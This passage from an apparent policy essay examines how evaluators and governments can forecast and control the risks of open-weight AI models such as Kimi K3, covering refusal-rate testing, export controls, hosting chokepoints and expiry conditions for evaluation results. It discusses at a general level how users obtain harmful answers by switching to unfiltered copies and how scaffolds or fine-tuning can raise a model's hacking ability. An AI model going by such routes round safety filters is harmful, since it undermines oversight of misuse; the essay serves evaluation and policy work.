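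The same idea could make a frequently updated chatbot easier to forecast. Suppose the provider's plan requires every new version to refuse at least 98% of 300 newly chosen harmful requests. A version with a true refusal rate of 99% would pass about 97% of the time, while one with a true rate of only 95% would pass less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who trusts the provider to follow the plan can forecast next year's refusal rate without knowing what the updates will be.

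Updating a device under an approved procedure requires control over the device, but the evaluator doesn't need to have that control. The FDA never updates a device itself. It approves the manufacturer's procedure for updates and can act against a manufacturer that doesn't follow it. Moonshot could not offer such a procedure for copies of K3 that strangers hold, because it can't make those people run the required tests. A manufacturer that builds a medical device around downloaded weights could, because it controls the copy inside its own product.

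### Monitoring without restriction in the United States

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. Its *Recommendations* said there wasn't enough evidence about the added risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. It admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

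NTIA's plan relied on the best hosted models as an early warning, because open models will probably gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during the delay, since nobody can fully remove an ability from the world's open models once one of them has it. UK AISI warned that its July 2026 estimate of the delay for hacking abilities does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

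The United States has followed parts of this advice. CAISI now collects the kind of evidence NTIA wanted, such as the K3 assessment. But the assessment only compares K3 with other models and contains no threshold for triggering a response, so a reader can't tell what result would have led either government to act.

Policy on model weights has changed several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public, which left most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In June 2026, it used export law to order Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, a hosted model.

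By late July, the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. China was apparently considering export limits on its own AI technology, including open-weight models. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's new framework for AI models as effectively a licensing system. The government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. An evaluator forecasting what will happen to an open model in the United States therefore has to guess both the rules and how people will use the model.

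### Leverage after the weights are public

A government that can't recall a model can still pressure the companies most people rely on to use it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* suggests that an American ban on a dangerous model could reach chokepoints such as Hugging Face and similar sites, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers to run open models.

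How much this achieves depends on the size of the model. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Storing them takes 18 specialized chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for the conversation. Most people who want to use K3 will have to rent such equipment or go through a company that runs the model. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed the same way, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a cloud company has no influence over it.

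Hosts can also restore some of the safeguards that a model loses when its weights become public. In the earlier example, people got 200 harmful answers a day from copies without a filter. If 80% of the use goes through hosts with a filter that blocks 95% of harmful answers, the total falls to 48, of which 40 come from the copies without a filter. But people who want harmful answers can switch to those copies. If they account for 60 of the original 200 answers and all of them switch, the total is about 94, about twice what an evaluator who ignored the switching would forecast.

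Companies that build products on a model, such as banks and hospitals, can decide which version to install, limit what it may do and keep records of its actions. Regulators and insurers can require them to do so. Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open-Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. A license influences companies that can be sued but not anonymous attackers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese developers give weights away to sell the services around them and make customers dependent. A developer that succeeds keeps some influence over its paying customers after losing control of the weights.

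Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, is more pessimistic about export controls and thinks they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Schiffer and Khawam may both be right, because a control that fails to slow a rival government could still keep a large model away from amateurs who can't afford to run it privately.

These measures mainly affect people who depend on a legitimate company. They make forecasts about ordinary use more reliable, since a few large hosts will account for much of it and could publish how often their filters block something. They do little to help forecast what a well-equipped attacker will do.

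### Expiry dates and retest conditions

Evaluators already hint that their results will go out of date. When CAISI evaluated K3's predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it called the model the most capable from a Chinese developer "at the time of its release". The institutes labeled their K3 assessment preliminary. A hospital or regulator can't tell from either description when to stop relying on the results.

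An evaluator could put a date on a forecast by estimating how often such forecasts fail. If there is a chance q each month that something makes the forecast wrong, the chance that it still holds after t months is (1 − q)^t. Someone who wants to be at least 80% sure can rely on it for

t = log 0.8 / log(1 − q)

months. This gives 22 months if q is 1%, a little over four months if q is 5%, and two months if q is 10%. Nobody has good estimates of q for AI models, but evaluators who recorded when their old forecasts failed could begin to make some.

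Different claims about the same model need different terms. The table applies this to conclusions that a reader might draw from the K3 assessment.

| Conclusion | What could make it wrong | Suitable term |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified K3 can sometimes complete the simulated network attack | Nothing | None |
| K3 is the best open-weight model at hacking | A stronger release | Until the next major open-weight model |
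| K3 can't take over Chrome's engine | Better scaffolds, more computing time or further training | A few months, or until somebody does it |
| Moonshot's hosted K3 will not block hacking requests | A new filter | Until Moonshot changes the service |

Some regulators already use conditions of this kind. A developer can argue to the European Commission that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, and may use forecasts of the model's test scores as evidence. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse the decision. The EU code of practice uses a date instead, and developers that sign it update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

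Conditions have an advantage over dates because important changes can happen at any time. If the institutes had set their K3 results to expire after six months, the results would have been valid until January 2027, even though K3.1 Pro came out in October. A condition requiring a new test whenever anyone published a version with substantial further training would have applied as soon as K3.1 Pro came out.

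But a condition works only if somebody notices that it has been met. The provider of a hosted model can tell the evaluator about every change it makes. Nobody will report a version that a criminal group trains in private, so an evaluator of open weights also needs a date, based on an estimate of how long such a group would need to improve the model.

An expiry date can mislead readers into treating a forecast as guaranteed until that date, or into assuming that the model becomes dangerous the day after. The evaluator should state the reason for the date, such as an expected improvement in scaffolds, so that readers can treat the forecast as expiring sooner if the improvement comes early.

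Retesting is easier with open weights than with a hosted model. UK AISI needs no permission from Moonshot to test K3 again in 2028, and it can fine-tune the model or put it in a new scaffold as an attacker would. An outside evaluator of a hosted model depends on the provider for access, and the provider may have retired the version from the first test. To estimate how an open-weight model behaves in ordinary conversations, an evaluator can use public chat data.

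A bad result is easier to act on when people can use the model only through a host. If a retest in 2028 showed that better scaffolds had made K3 far more dangerous, hosts could stop offering it and companies could repair the flaws it exploits, but anyone who had kept a copy could still run it.
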